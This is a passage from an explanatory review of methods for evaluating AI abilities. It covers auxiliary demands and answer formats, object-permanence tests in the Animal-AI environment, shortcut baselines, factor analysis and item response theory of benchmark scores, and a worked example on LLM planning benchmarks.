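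An accuracy curve can help decide between theories of a component because the theories predict different shapes. If each distractor had an independent 5% chance of misleading a model, accuracy would fall to about 60% with ten distractors and 36% with twenty. If the model could instead screen out a fixed number of distractors, accuracy would stay level up to that number and then drop sharply. A single score at ten distractors could fit either theory.

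The paper describes the battery's design but leaves its calibration and all model scores to a companion release, so it offers no evidence yet that real curves take the predicted shapes or that the five evaluations measure five different things. The battery also has few items per sub-task type, about 22 on average, which gives a margin of error of about 21 percentage points for a score near 50%. Drawing a curve will therefore require pooling many sub-tasks.

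Making a test harder along one axis can also add an auxiliary demand. More distractors usually mean a longer text, and a model might fail because of the length. The evaluator can check by replacing the distractors with the same amount of neutral text. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of tests for 54 open-weight models, uses a similar control in its recursive mindreading task, where models answer both mental-state questions and control questions at levels 1 to 7. If accuracy falls equally on both, the growing complexity of the text is the likelier cause, but if it falls only on the mental-state questions, the difficulty lies in keeping track of mental states.

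### How the answer format can hide an ability

Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the name. Developmental psychologists concluded from results like this that a test can hide what a child knows if it also demands too much of other abilities. Hu and Frank asked whether tests can hide what language models know in the same way, and whether the effect is larger for weaker models.

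Hu and Frank compared a more demanding method with a less demanding one in four domains. Two domains tested reasoning, one with digit patterns and the other with trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. (The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50.) In both, the more demanding method required the model to produce the answer, while the less demanding one only required it to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The other two domains were word prediction and grammar. For these, the more demanding method was to ask the model a question about the text, and the less demanding one was to read off the probabilities it assigned to the text itself. In the grammar task, for instance, Hu and Frank either asked which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one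 the model assigned a higher probability.

They tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models, and the trend was statistically significant in every domain except the trick questions. They also tested ten training snapshots of one model, OLMo 7B, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier in training. An evaluator who used only the demanding methods could therefore think the model had just gained an ability when it had only become able to handle the test's added demands.

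The evidence has some weak points. The grammar result was barely significant (*p* = 0.046), and the gap hardly changed with model size in Pythia, one of the five model families. Hu and Frank also tried only one wording of each question about language. The models they tested are now old, and none had been further trained to follow instructions, as chat models are.

Pasternak tested 17 newer models that did have that training, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with 0.6 billion to 35 billion parameters. The test used 282 pairs of sentences about emphasis, each in eight styles such as capitals and bold type. Every model did better than chance when judged by the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. The smaller models did significantly worse when Pasternak asked them about the sentences, and larger models generally handled the questions better, as Hu and Frank would predict.

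Some of the larger models reversed the pattern. Qwen3.5 27B and three of the Gemma 4 models scored higher when asked which sentence was better than when their probabilities were compared, with at least one of the two wordings Pasternak tried, and the difference was large in the Gemma models. Pasternak argues that models rarely emphasise a word unprompted, so both sentences are improbable and comparing their probabilities is unreliable. A second experiment replaced the capitals and bold type with random symbols, which are even less like a model's usual output. Accuracy fell more for probability comparisons than for direct choices, and direct choices did significantly better in more than twice as many cases as before.

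Reading off probabilities therefore has its own auxiliary demand, since the test sentences have to resemble what the model would normally write. No format is the least demanding for every model and task. Probabilities still seem safer for small models, and an evaluator who relies on questions alone is likely to underestimate these models' abilities. Neither study covers the largest commercial models, whose developers often don't release the probabilities.

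Format still matters for models that reason at length before answering. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports that 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and scored between 74.5% and 83.1% on three kinds of grading other solutions, while the gap between solving and grading was much wider for large reasoning models. Whether this gap is an effect of format depends on the construct. Grading may just be another way to test mathematical reasoning, but if the evaluator wants to measure how well a model notices errors, grading is the component itself and solving is the wrong test.

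Testing the same ability in several formats helps an evaluator find failures that come from the format. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* describes a benchmark that presents many of its spatial tasks both as text and as images, so if a model fails only the image version, the problem could be its vision. It is best to report the score for each format. An evaluator who wants to report only the best format should choose it using a separate set of items, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

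### Object permanence in the Animal-AI environment

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* (Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues, 2022) adapts methods from psychology into O-PIAAGETS, a test battery for software agents. It runs in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena where an agent collects rewards and avoids red danger zones. According to Burden and colleagues, the battery has over 13,000 items that require object permanence and over 250,000 simpler ones that help rule out other explanations for an agent's results.

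Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 required object permanence. Besides basic tasks such as climbing a ramp or going round a wall, there were three types, each with a matching control:

- In the *cup task*, which comes from research on primates, a reward falls into one of three walled areas and the agent has to choose a ramp. It can't climb back out, so it gets only one choice. In the control, the walls are transparent or absent.
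- In the *grid task*, the reward falls into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. In the control, the holes are too shallow to hide it.
- In the *chick task*, which comes from experiments on day-old chicks, the reward rolls behind a wall. In some versions the lights go out while it is still halfway between the two sides, and the agent has to work out where it went. In the control, the reward stays visible.

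The researchers trained ten agents with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3, in which an agent learns from the rewards it receives. They compared these agents with 30 children aged four to seven, who played a small selection of the tasks, and with agents that moved at random. They also wrote a "heuristic agent" that had no memory and followed fixed rules for approaching visible rewards, avoiding danger zones and going round walls. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of them passed.

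| Agent | Basic | Cup: control | Cup: hidden | Grid: control | Grid: hidden | Chick: control | Chick: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.4 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| PPO 1 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 5.7 | 40.6 | 21.4 |
| Dreamer 4 | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 20.8 | 5.7 | 26.6 | 25.4 |
| Heuristic | 98.5 | 41.8 | 11.5 | 58.0 | 3.9 | 68.4 | 48.6 |
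| Children | 98.6 | 47.2 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 70.8 | 68.2 |

The controls are most helpful in the grid task, where Dreamer 3 passed 70% of them but only 6% of the tasks with a hidden reward. Poor steering can't explain the difference, because both versions require the agent to reach a hole and drop into it. Familiarity could still explain part of the gap, since Dreamer 3 had trained on all the controls but none of the hidden-reward tasks.

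In the cup task, none of the ten trained agents passed more than 7% of the controls, where the reward is in plain view, while random movement passed 12.5%. Agents that can't reach a visible reward will also fail to reach a hidden one, whether or not they have object permanence, so their near-zero scores on the hidden-reward tasks are not evidence that they lack it.

The children did better on the hidden cup tasks than on the control, although the difference was not statistically significant. Each child did only one cup control, in a practice round before the main test, so they may still have been learning how to move. A control needs enough items and the same conditions as the test. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. That is a fair summary of the data, but the trained agents' results apply only to these two methods and this training.

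### Success by a shortcut

The heuristic agent passed many tasks without the component they were meant to test. It could not remember a reward that had gone out of sight, yet it passed 48.6% of the chick tasks with a hidden reward, more than any of the trained agents, probably because going round a wall sometimes brought the reward back into view. Random movement passed 3.1%, so an evaluator who used it as the only comparison would have overrated the heuristic agent.

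Correcting for auxiliary demands makes this error worse. The heuristic agent was designed without the target ability, but dividing its hidden score by its control score (0.486 / 0.684) gives it about 0.71 for that ability. Dreamer 4, which had trained on some of the hidden-reward tasks, would get about 0.95 despite passing only a quarter of the hidden chick tasks. The division is valid only if success requires the target component, and a shortcut makes success possible without it.

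The remedy is to write the simplest program that might pass without the component and run it on every item. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) includes random agents, which show what chance performance looks like, and heuristic agents, which follow hand-written rules. A model's score counts as evidence of the component only to the extent that it beats these baselines. By this standard the grid task is much better than the chick task, because the heuristic agent passed only 3.9% of the grid task's hidden-reward items, about the same as random movement.

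Using several types of task can also rule out shortcuts that work in only some of them. An agent could pass many cup and grid tasks by going to where it last saw the reward, but this fails in chick tasks where the lights go out. Going behind the largest wall works in many chick tasks, but not in the cup task, where the walls are equally wide, or in the grid task, which has no walls. Voudouris and colleagues chose the tasks partly for this reason.

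Even so, a mixed battery can miss a shortcut. Burden and colleagues split into two teams. One simulated the results of 30 agents with known abilities, and the other used a statistical model to infer those abilities from the results. The second team's descriptions were right about 75% of the time, but it did not detect the "fraudsters", including agents that went to the last place they had seen the reward. The mix of items may partly explain this, since only 36 of the hidden-reward items were chick tasks and 550 were cup or grid tasks. The statistical model also had no information about each item's task type.

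Memorised answers are another shortcut, so test items should be new to the model. The organisers of the first Animal-AI competition hid the test tasks from entrants. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that publishing the tasks first would have made it impossible to see how systems perform without prior knowledge of them. Once the tasks were public, entrants would need to disclose how they had trained their agents. Evaluators of language models rarely know everything in the training text, so they do better to write new items or generate them with a program. Generated items are only partly new, though, because a model may have learned the template even if it has never seen the names and numbers.

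A stricter approach is to write items on which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described rules of invented languages to five models and asked for text that followed them. The rules combined features that are rare or unknown in real languages, and the descriptions contained no example outputs, so a model that only continued familiar word patterns would tend to break the rules. Most rules had three versions of the prompt with the same content, and each model produced 50 outputs per rule, so success did not depend on one lucky phrasing. For every rule, at least one model showed clear evidence of following it. The researchers think this refutes the view that language models only reuse superficial patterns. For an evaluator, the more useful conclusion is that reusing familiar patterns is a poor explanation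 of success on these items.

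## Checking whether the components are separate abilities

Even a well-controlled test for each component doesn't show that the components are separate abilities. An evaluator might write one set of items for drafting a plan and another for revising it, and find that models that do well on one always do equally well on the other. The two sets would then be measuring the same ability, at least in those models. Evaluators can check for this with a table of correlations, factor analysis, item response theory, or deliberate changes to a model.

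### Correlations across tests and formats

The simplest check is Campbell and Fiske's table of correlations, which needs at least two components and two formats. Suppose the evaluator tests both planning components in multiple choice and in free text, and then correlates the four sets of scores across many models. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Drafting, multiple choice | Revising, multiple choice | Drafting, free text |
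|---|---|---|---|
| Revising, multiple choice | .45 | | |
| Drafting, free text | .70 | .30 | |
| Revising, free text | .28 | .66 | .42 |

The correlations for the same component in different formats should be the highest, and they are (.70 and .66). Tests that share only a format correlate at .45 and .42, compared with .28 and .30 for tests that share neither, so format also affects scores. If drafting and revising were one ability, the .28 and .30 would be close to .70.

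Measurement error can make one ability look like two because it lowers the correlations between tests. To correct for it, the evaluator divides the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two tests each have a reliability of .80 and correlate .72, the corrected correlation is .72 / .80 = .90, which suggests that they measure largely the same ability.

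Discriminant validity is hard to establish for language models because their scores on almost all tests correlate. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was .64. Correlations ranged from .11, between a sports task and a logic puzzle about liars, to .93, between two tasks that involve recalling attributes from a list.

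### Factor analysis

A battery of 20 tests has 190 correlations, too many to judge by eye. Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors or latent variables, that could produce the whole table. It assumes that

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one model's scores, f is its level on each factor, and e is the error specific to each test. L contains the *loadings*, which give the strength of the link between each test and each factor.

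Suppose an algebra test and a geometry test both load .8 on one factor and .1 on another, while a summarising test loads .1 and .7. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two mathematics tests should be .8 × .8 + .1 × .1 = .65, and the correlation between algebra and summarising should be .8 × .1 + .1 × .7 = .15. Factor analysis works backwards from the correlations to the loadings. An exploratory analysis estimates all the loadings from the data, while in a confirmatory one the researcher decides in advance which tests belong to which factor and checks whether the data fit. Principal component analysis, a related method, leaves out e, so the quirks of a single test can end up in the estimated abilities.

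*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports an exploratory analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public set of benchmarks. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores. The researchers named them comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning, after the kinds of task most strongly associated with each.

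These names fit the factors only roughly. Two mathematics benchmarks loaded strongly on reasoning (.96 and .86), but so did CivilComments (.83), a test of recognising toxic comments, which the lead author had classified as a comprehension task. The deductive reasoning test bAbI loaded about equally on comprehension (.44) and reasoning (.40). The three factors also reproduced the data poorly. The comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected this with such a small sample, so they also ran a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples. It sorted the tasks into much the same groups.

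### Modelling each answer

Factor analysis of benchmarks usually starts from total scores, whereas item response theory works with single answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on one ability, θ, and the difficulty of the item, b:

P = σ(θ − b)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. A language model whose ability equals an item's difficulty therefore has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 points above the difficulty, the chance is 0.88, and if it is 1 point below, the chance is 0.27. The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the right and wrong answers. Fuller versions allow for lucky guesses and for items that separate strong from weak models more sharply than others.

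This formula assumes that one number per language model is enough. To test that assumption, the evaluator can fit a formula with several abilities and see whether it better predicts answers that were left out of the fitting. There are two common ways of combining the abilities:

- Compensatory: P = σ(Σθ_k − d), which adds the abilities and subtracts one overall difficulty, d.
- Noncompensatory: P = Πσ(θ_k − b_k), which works out a separate chance for each ability and multiplies them.

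If a model has an ability of 2 in drafting plans and −1 in revising them, and all of an item's difficulties are 0, the compensatory formula gives σ(2 − 1) = σ(1) = 0.73. The noncompensatory formula gives σ(2) × σ(−1) = 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24.

Under the compensatory formula, a model that drafts plans very well can make up for revising them poorly, perhaps because its drafts rarely need changes. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. Under the noncompensatory formula, every item requires both steps, so the weaker ability limits the chance of success. If the model's drafting improved from 2 to 5, its chance of success would rise to 0.98 under the compensatory formula but only from 0.24 to 0.27 under the noncompensatory one.

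An evaluator can't tell which formula is right from one model's score, because they don't know the difficulties in advance. With d set to 2.17, for example, the compensatory formula would also give 0.24. The evaluator has to compare uneven models with balanced ones. A model with 0.5 in both abilities has the same total as the one above, so the compensatory formula predicts the same score for both, whatever the difficulty. The noncompensatory formula predicts 0.39 for the balanced model and 0.24 for the uneven one.

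The items also have to differ in how much they depend on each ability. If every item depends equally on drafting and revising, the compensatory formula contains only the sum of the two abilities, and no amount of data can distinguish that sum from a single ability. Practical versions of the formula therefore give each ability its own weight for each item, and the battery should include some items that depend mostly on drafting and others that depend mostly on revising.

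### Three abilities, two or one

Researchers disagree about how many underlying abilities language models have. Burnell and colleagues found three factors. The ADeLe Team, whose test battery takes a different approach, reports that Ilić found one general factor in 2023 and that the research organisation Epoch AI found two components in 2025.

Kearns describes a later study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to group tests by the categories of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, but could not get an acceptable fit. A model with a general factor and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge did fit acceptably. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

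The ADeLe Team attributes the conflicting counts mainly to differences in the models and tests used. Factor analysis depends on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. For example, some early language models could follow instructions and others could not, so instruction following might appear as a factor among them. If every model in the sample could follow instructions, that factor would disappear even though the models still had the ability. A narrow choice of tests can also hide an ability. Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, which are unlikely to reveal a separate ability to understand other people.

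This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different methods. Epoch AI used principal components, while Ilić and Gignac specified their factors in advance. The counts may also conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues' three factors correlate with one another (.51 for comprehension and reasoning, .43 for comprehension and language modelling, and .22 for reasoning and language modelling). A researcher could describe the same scores as three related abilities or as one general ability with three branches.

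### Size, ancestry and small samples

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so two unrelated abilities can correlate simply because the sample contains both small and large models. A standard formula removes the part of a correlation between x and y that a third variable, n, accounts for:

(r_xy − r_xn r_yn) / √((1 − r_xn²)(1 − r_yn²))

In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of model size correlates with comprehension at .70, reasoning at .51 and language modelling at .49. Controlling for size reduces the correlation between comprehension and reasoning from .51 to .25, between comprehension and language modelling from .43 to .14, and between reasoning and language modelling from .22 to about zero. These are rough figures from 29 models, but they suggest that size explains much of the overlap between the factors.

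The 29 models are not independent either. Seventeen came from OpenAI or Cohere, and many were different sizes or versions of the same model. Related models share training data and design, so each provides less new evidence than an unrelated one would. If a company's training data happened to cover both law and chemistry well, scores in the two subjects would rise together in all its models, even if the subjects relied on separate abilities.

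The sample of models was also small for the number of tests. A three-factor analysis of 27 tests requires estimating 81 loadings, 27 error terms and 3 correlations between factors, or 111 numbers in all. Adding items to each test would make the scores more precise but would not increase the number of models.

Kearns used a much larger sample, from a public ranking called the OpenLLM Leaderboard, and tried to separate size from ability. The thesis compares four analyses with five factors each. Two use the raw scores. The other two convert each score with the inverse of an item response curve, because scores flatten out near the guessing rate and near 100%. In one analysis of each pair, the factors can depend on the number of parameters, n:

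B = L[w log n] + E

B is the table of scores, L again contains the loadings, w shows how strongly each factor depends on size, and E is error.

When the analysis used raw scores and left out model size, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and that factor was related to size. When the analysis used converted scores and included size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size, and that this is also the best explanation for the general ability Ilić and Gignac reported.

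Other results in the thesis weaken this conclusion. With converted scores but no information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as when size was included. Converting the scores was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from .64 to .48. A better measure of scale might remove more, since the number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model learned from.

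Kearns does have evidence that size belongs in the analysis. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity:

BIC = d ln(m) − 2 ln(ℓ)

Here d is the number of estimated quantities, m is the number of language models, and ℓ is the likelihood of the data under the analysis. A lower BIC is better, and including size reduced it from 222,703 to 219,439 for converted scores. However, this calculation treats all 4,395 models as independent. A year earlier, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the same leaderboard and kept only 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

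Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict scores on a new task. Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of the hidden task's scores to learn how the abilities relate to it, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when predicting from size alone. Predicting from principal components gave an error of 1.47, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference came from a single task.

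### Rating the items instead

All these methods estimate abilities by comparing models, so adding new models can change the results for old ones. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by rating what each item requires. Their battery, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive capacities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two cover other sources of difficulty, namely how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

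Each scale runs from 0, where the item doesn't require the capacity, to 5 and above. Each step up is supposed to mean that roughly a tenth as many people could answer the item. The language model GPT-4o rated all the items, using a written guide with three examples for each level. To check its ratings, five authors rated 900 items, three to an item, and settled their disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged .86 on an index where .70 counts as good. People who had not helped develop the scales might agree with it less.

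To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues take the items at each level, leaving out items with a higher demand on another scale. They plot the share of correct answers against the level and fit a falling curve. The ability is the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences. A model's abilities on all 18 scales make up its profile, which doesn't change when other models are added to the comparison.

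Evaluators can then compare a system's ability profile with an item's demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They would predict failure because the second ability is 2 and the item demands 4. This is close to the noncompensatory formula, since the system's surplus in the other abilities doesn't make up for the shortfall.

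Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They also did better at understanding other minds, although only about 300 items tested that ability.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a program for each model to predict, from an item's ratings alone, whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the item's text, and with a program that used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The table shows the probability that each method ranked an item the model got right above one it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance.

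| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the ADeLe scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings are most useful for unfamiliar material, where the other methods lose more of their accuracy. They can also show which abilities existing benchmarks require. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with those they measure according to the ratings, and found no overlap for nine of them. Factor analyses that treat each of these benchmarks as a test of a single ability are therefore likely to mix several abilities together.

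None of this shows that language models have 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues chose the scales in advance. They checked that items can be high on one scale and low on another, but a model's abilities could still rise and fall together. The way they calculate abilities also makes some overlap likely. An item at level 4 in both logical reasoning and formal sciences counts towards both abilities, so one wrong answer lowers both. They also report that as few as six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set. The ratings are good evidence about which items will be hard for a model, but evaluators need another way to find out whether two of its abilities are separate.

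### Dissociation by intervention

A more direct way to test whether two abilities are separate is to change one and see what happens to the other. In a *single dissociation*, an intervention changes performance on test A but not test B. In a *double dissociation*, a second intervention also does the reverse. Psychologists have long applied this reasoning to brain injuries, where one patient may lose an ability that another keeps.

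A single dissociation is weaker evidence of separate abilities than it looks, because a difference in test difficulty can produce one. Suppose two tests depend on the same ability, and an intervention lowers it from 3 to 1. If the probability of a correct answer is P = σ(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty, the expected score on a hard test with a difficulty of 1 falls from 88% to 50%. On an easy test with a difficulty of −3, it falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. An evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the intervention had damaged one ability and spared another.

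A double dissociation rules out this explanation, provided that both interventions lower scores or both raise them. If both tests depend only on one ability, the intervention that leaves that ability lower must also leave both scores lower than the other intervention does. One ability therefore can't explain why the score on test A is lower after the first intervention than after the second, while the score on test B is higher.

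Language models are well suited to such experiments because researchers can copy them exactly. The evaluator could train one copy on drafting plans and another on revising them, then test the original and both copies on both tasks. Suppose the original scores 70% on drafting and 60% on revising. If the first copy scores 85% and 60%, and the second 70% and 78%, that is a double dissociation. Differences in size and ancestry can't explain it, because all three started out as the same model. Kearns suggests another intervention for future work, altering the parts of a network linked to an ability.

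The evaluator still has to rule out auxiliary demands. If all the drafting exercises were multiple choice and all the revising exercises were free text, the copies might have learned only the formats. The evaluator should therefore run the matching control for each test and score both copies on new items in a format that neither practised. If training on drafting improves both scores, drafting and revising may share an ability, or the training may have been too broad to separate them.

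The study by Burnell and colleagues contains a possible dissociation of this kind. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, correlated .44 with reasoning and −.50 with language modelling. If tuning improved one and worsened the other, that alone would rule out a single ability behind both. But the models compared also differ in size, maker and training data. Tuning may also shift a model's writing away from ordinary text, so the model could get worse at predicting such text without losing any linguistic ability. A better test would compare each model before and after tuning and add a measure of language that doesn't depend on predicting ordinary text.

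## Worked example: planning

Planning is a useful construct to start with because computer science defines it formally. Burnell and colleagues list it under executive functions, but the formal definition lets evaluators derive its components from the task itself, without relying on human psychology.

### A problem with three blocks

Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, use a standard definition with four parts. A planning problem has a list of facts that can be true or false, an initial state (the facts that are true at the start), a set of actions, and a goal (the facts that have to be true at the end). Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects. In state *s*, an action leads to the state

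(*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*

where *del* contains the facts it makes false and *add* the facts it makes true. Everything else stays the same. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, with every action's preconditions true when its turn comes.

Suppose a robot arm can hold one block at a time. Block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the arm is empty. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A block is clear if nothing is on it and the arm isn't holding it. When empty, the arm can lift any clear block. It can put a held block on the table or on a clear block. The shortest plan has six actions: lift C, put C on the table, lift B, put B on C, lift A, and put A on B.

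Kokel and colleagues looked at what planning programs have to work out along the way and arrived at eight subtasks:

| Subtask | Question | A correct answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are possible now? | Lift C and lift B |
| Progression | What changes if the arm lifts C? | The arm holds C and A is clear; C is no longer on A or clear, and the arm is no longer empty |
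| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | A is on A |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become possible? | Put A on A |
| Validation | Which action fails first in "lift C, put C on the table, lift A, lift B"? | Lift B, because the arm is holding A |
| Justification | Which one or two consecutive actions can the plan do without? | "Lift B, put B on the table", if the plan starts with them |
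| Landmarks | Which fact, not in the initial state or the goal, must become true in every plan? | A is clear |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal one step closer? | Lift C |

The benchmark has ten questions on each subtask in each of 13 domains, such as ferries and logistics, for a total of 1,040. Language models write their own answers, and a program checks them.

PlanBench, an earlier benchmark from 2023, also had some narrower questions, but researchers mostly used it to test whether models could produce whole plans, and a failed plan doesn't show what went wrong. Its problems are now too easy for some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of the problems across four PlanBench datasets.

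The subtasks of ACPBench Hard also have auxiliary demands. For applicability, a model gets no credit unless it lists every possible action and no others. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 44% under this rule and would have scored 57% with partial credit. In validation, it scored 26%, compared with 78% for the smaller o1-mini, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position. Counting those as correct would raise its score to about 90%. The sample question in the paper numbers the actions from zero without saying so, which may explain some of these errors, although some of o1-preview's answers were one too high and others one too low.

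The action reachability questions also allow shortcuts. "None" is the right answer when every action can become possible, and it accounted for all eight of o1-mini's correct answers and nine of o1-preview's 16. Most of the other correct answers, across all models, said that a block can't be placed on or removed from itself. A model can give either answer without exploring what might happen later.

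### Evidence for two planning abilities

Eight subtasks don't have to mean eight abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the 1,040 items to look for the abilities behind them. They list eleven open models: six Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, three Gemma 4 models and two Granite 3.3 models. There were three conditions:

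- In the *direct* condition, the model answered immediately.
- In the *chain-of-thought* condition, it reasoned step by step first.
- In the *scratchpad* condition, it could also keep files of the states it had found, the ones it had checked and the dead ends.

Huang and colleagues treated each combination of model and condition as a separate test taker. They then fitted response formulas with one to four abilities, both compensatory (strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another) and noncompensatory (it can't). The table shows the main results, and lower is better in all three columns. AIC is similar to BIC, but its penalty for extra parameters doesn't depend on sample size.

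| Abilities | Formula | Error on held-out answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single ability | 0.3571 | 21,244.7 | 21,459.5 |
| 2 | Compensatory | 0.3528 | 23,032.8 | 23,462.3 |
| 2 | Noncompensatory | 0.3249 | 20,978.2 | 21,407.8 |
| 3 | Noncompensatory | 0.3208 | 22,823.8 | 23,468.1 |
| 4 | Noncompensatory | 0.3194 | 24,773.3 | 25,632.4 |

Huang and colleagues chose the noncompensatory formula with two abilities because it had the lowest AIC and BIC. Formulas with three or four abilities predicted held-out answers slightly better, but adding the second ability gave 85% of the improvement from one ability to four.

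One ability, called *operational reasoning*, is working out what is possible now and what an action would change. The formula gives each subtask a difficulty score for each ability, where 0 is the average. Applicability (1.74), validation (1.51), next action (0.64) and progression (0.31) are harder than average on operational reasoning.

The other ability is *structural enumeration*, working out what can or must happen across all the states that could follow. Action reachability (3.63), landmarks (0.64) and reachability (0.50) depend on it most. Justification requires little of either ability.

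There is good reason to expect such a split, because checking applicability requires looking at only one state, while checking reachability can require searching through very many. Three blocks on a table can form 13 arrangements, but ten blocks can form almost 59 million.

Huang and colleagues also found that larger models and longer reasoning improved only operational reasoning. In a regression, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Compared with direct answers, chain-of-thought raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39, while the scratchpad raised operational reasoning by 1.97 and lowered structural enumeration by 1.19.

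If this is right, developers can't expect bigger models or more thinking time to fix every weakness in planning.

### How well the evidence supports the split

The comparison of formulas came from an earlier round of the study and used only 27 test takers, made up of nine models in three conditions each. The test takers were not independent, because a model has the same parameters in all three conditions and many of the models are related.

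The sample size also determines which formula has the lower BIC. The formula with two abilities has 1,089 more parameters than the formula with one, and BIC adds a penalty of ln(*m*) for each, where *m* is the sample size. Its better fit lowers BIC by 2,444.5. The published BIC values correspond to *m* = 9, the number of models, which makes the extra penalty 2,393 and leaves the two-ability formula with a slightly lower BIC. With *m* = 10 the penalty would be 2,508, and with all 27 test takers it would be 3,589, so BIC would favour a single ability. AIC and the held-out answers still favour two. But Huang and colleagues held out individual answers at random, so the data used to fit the formula usually included the same model's answer to the same question in another condition. This makes the held-out answers a weak test of whether the two abilities would predict a new model's results.

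The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the abilities can compensate for each other. The study's compensatory formula gives every ability equal weight on every item, so it could not have done meaningfully better than the one-ability formula. A fair test would have used separate weights for each item. The study also didn't try a one-ability formula in which some items separate strong and weak models more sharply than others, and such differences between items might explain part of the improvement.

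An appendix reports several robustness checks. In one, the researchers shuffled the subtask labels 1,000 times, and the real labels always gave a better fit. In another, they shuffled the right and wrong answers while keeping each item's and each test taker's total, with the same result. They also replaced the separate subtask difficulties with one common value, which made the fit worse. These checks show that the subtasks differ and that the pattern of answers isn't random, but they don't establish that there are two abilities. All of them used the two-ability formula, and a one-ability model with subtasks of unequal difficulty could also pass them.

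The claim that structural enumeration barely improves with size concerns an estimated ability rather than scores. With chain-of-thought, the larger, 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 56.9% on reachability and 53.8% on landmarks, clearly better than the averages of 28.5% and 29.3% in the study's comparison of answer formats. The noncompensatory formula attributes most of such gains to operational reasoning because it assumes that every item requires both abilities. The ability estimates also used model size as a predictor, so the regression is not an independent check.

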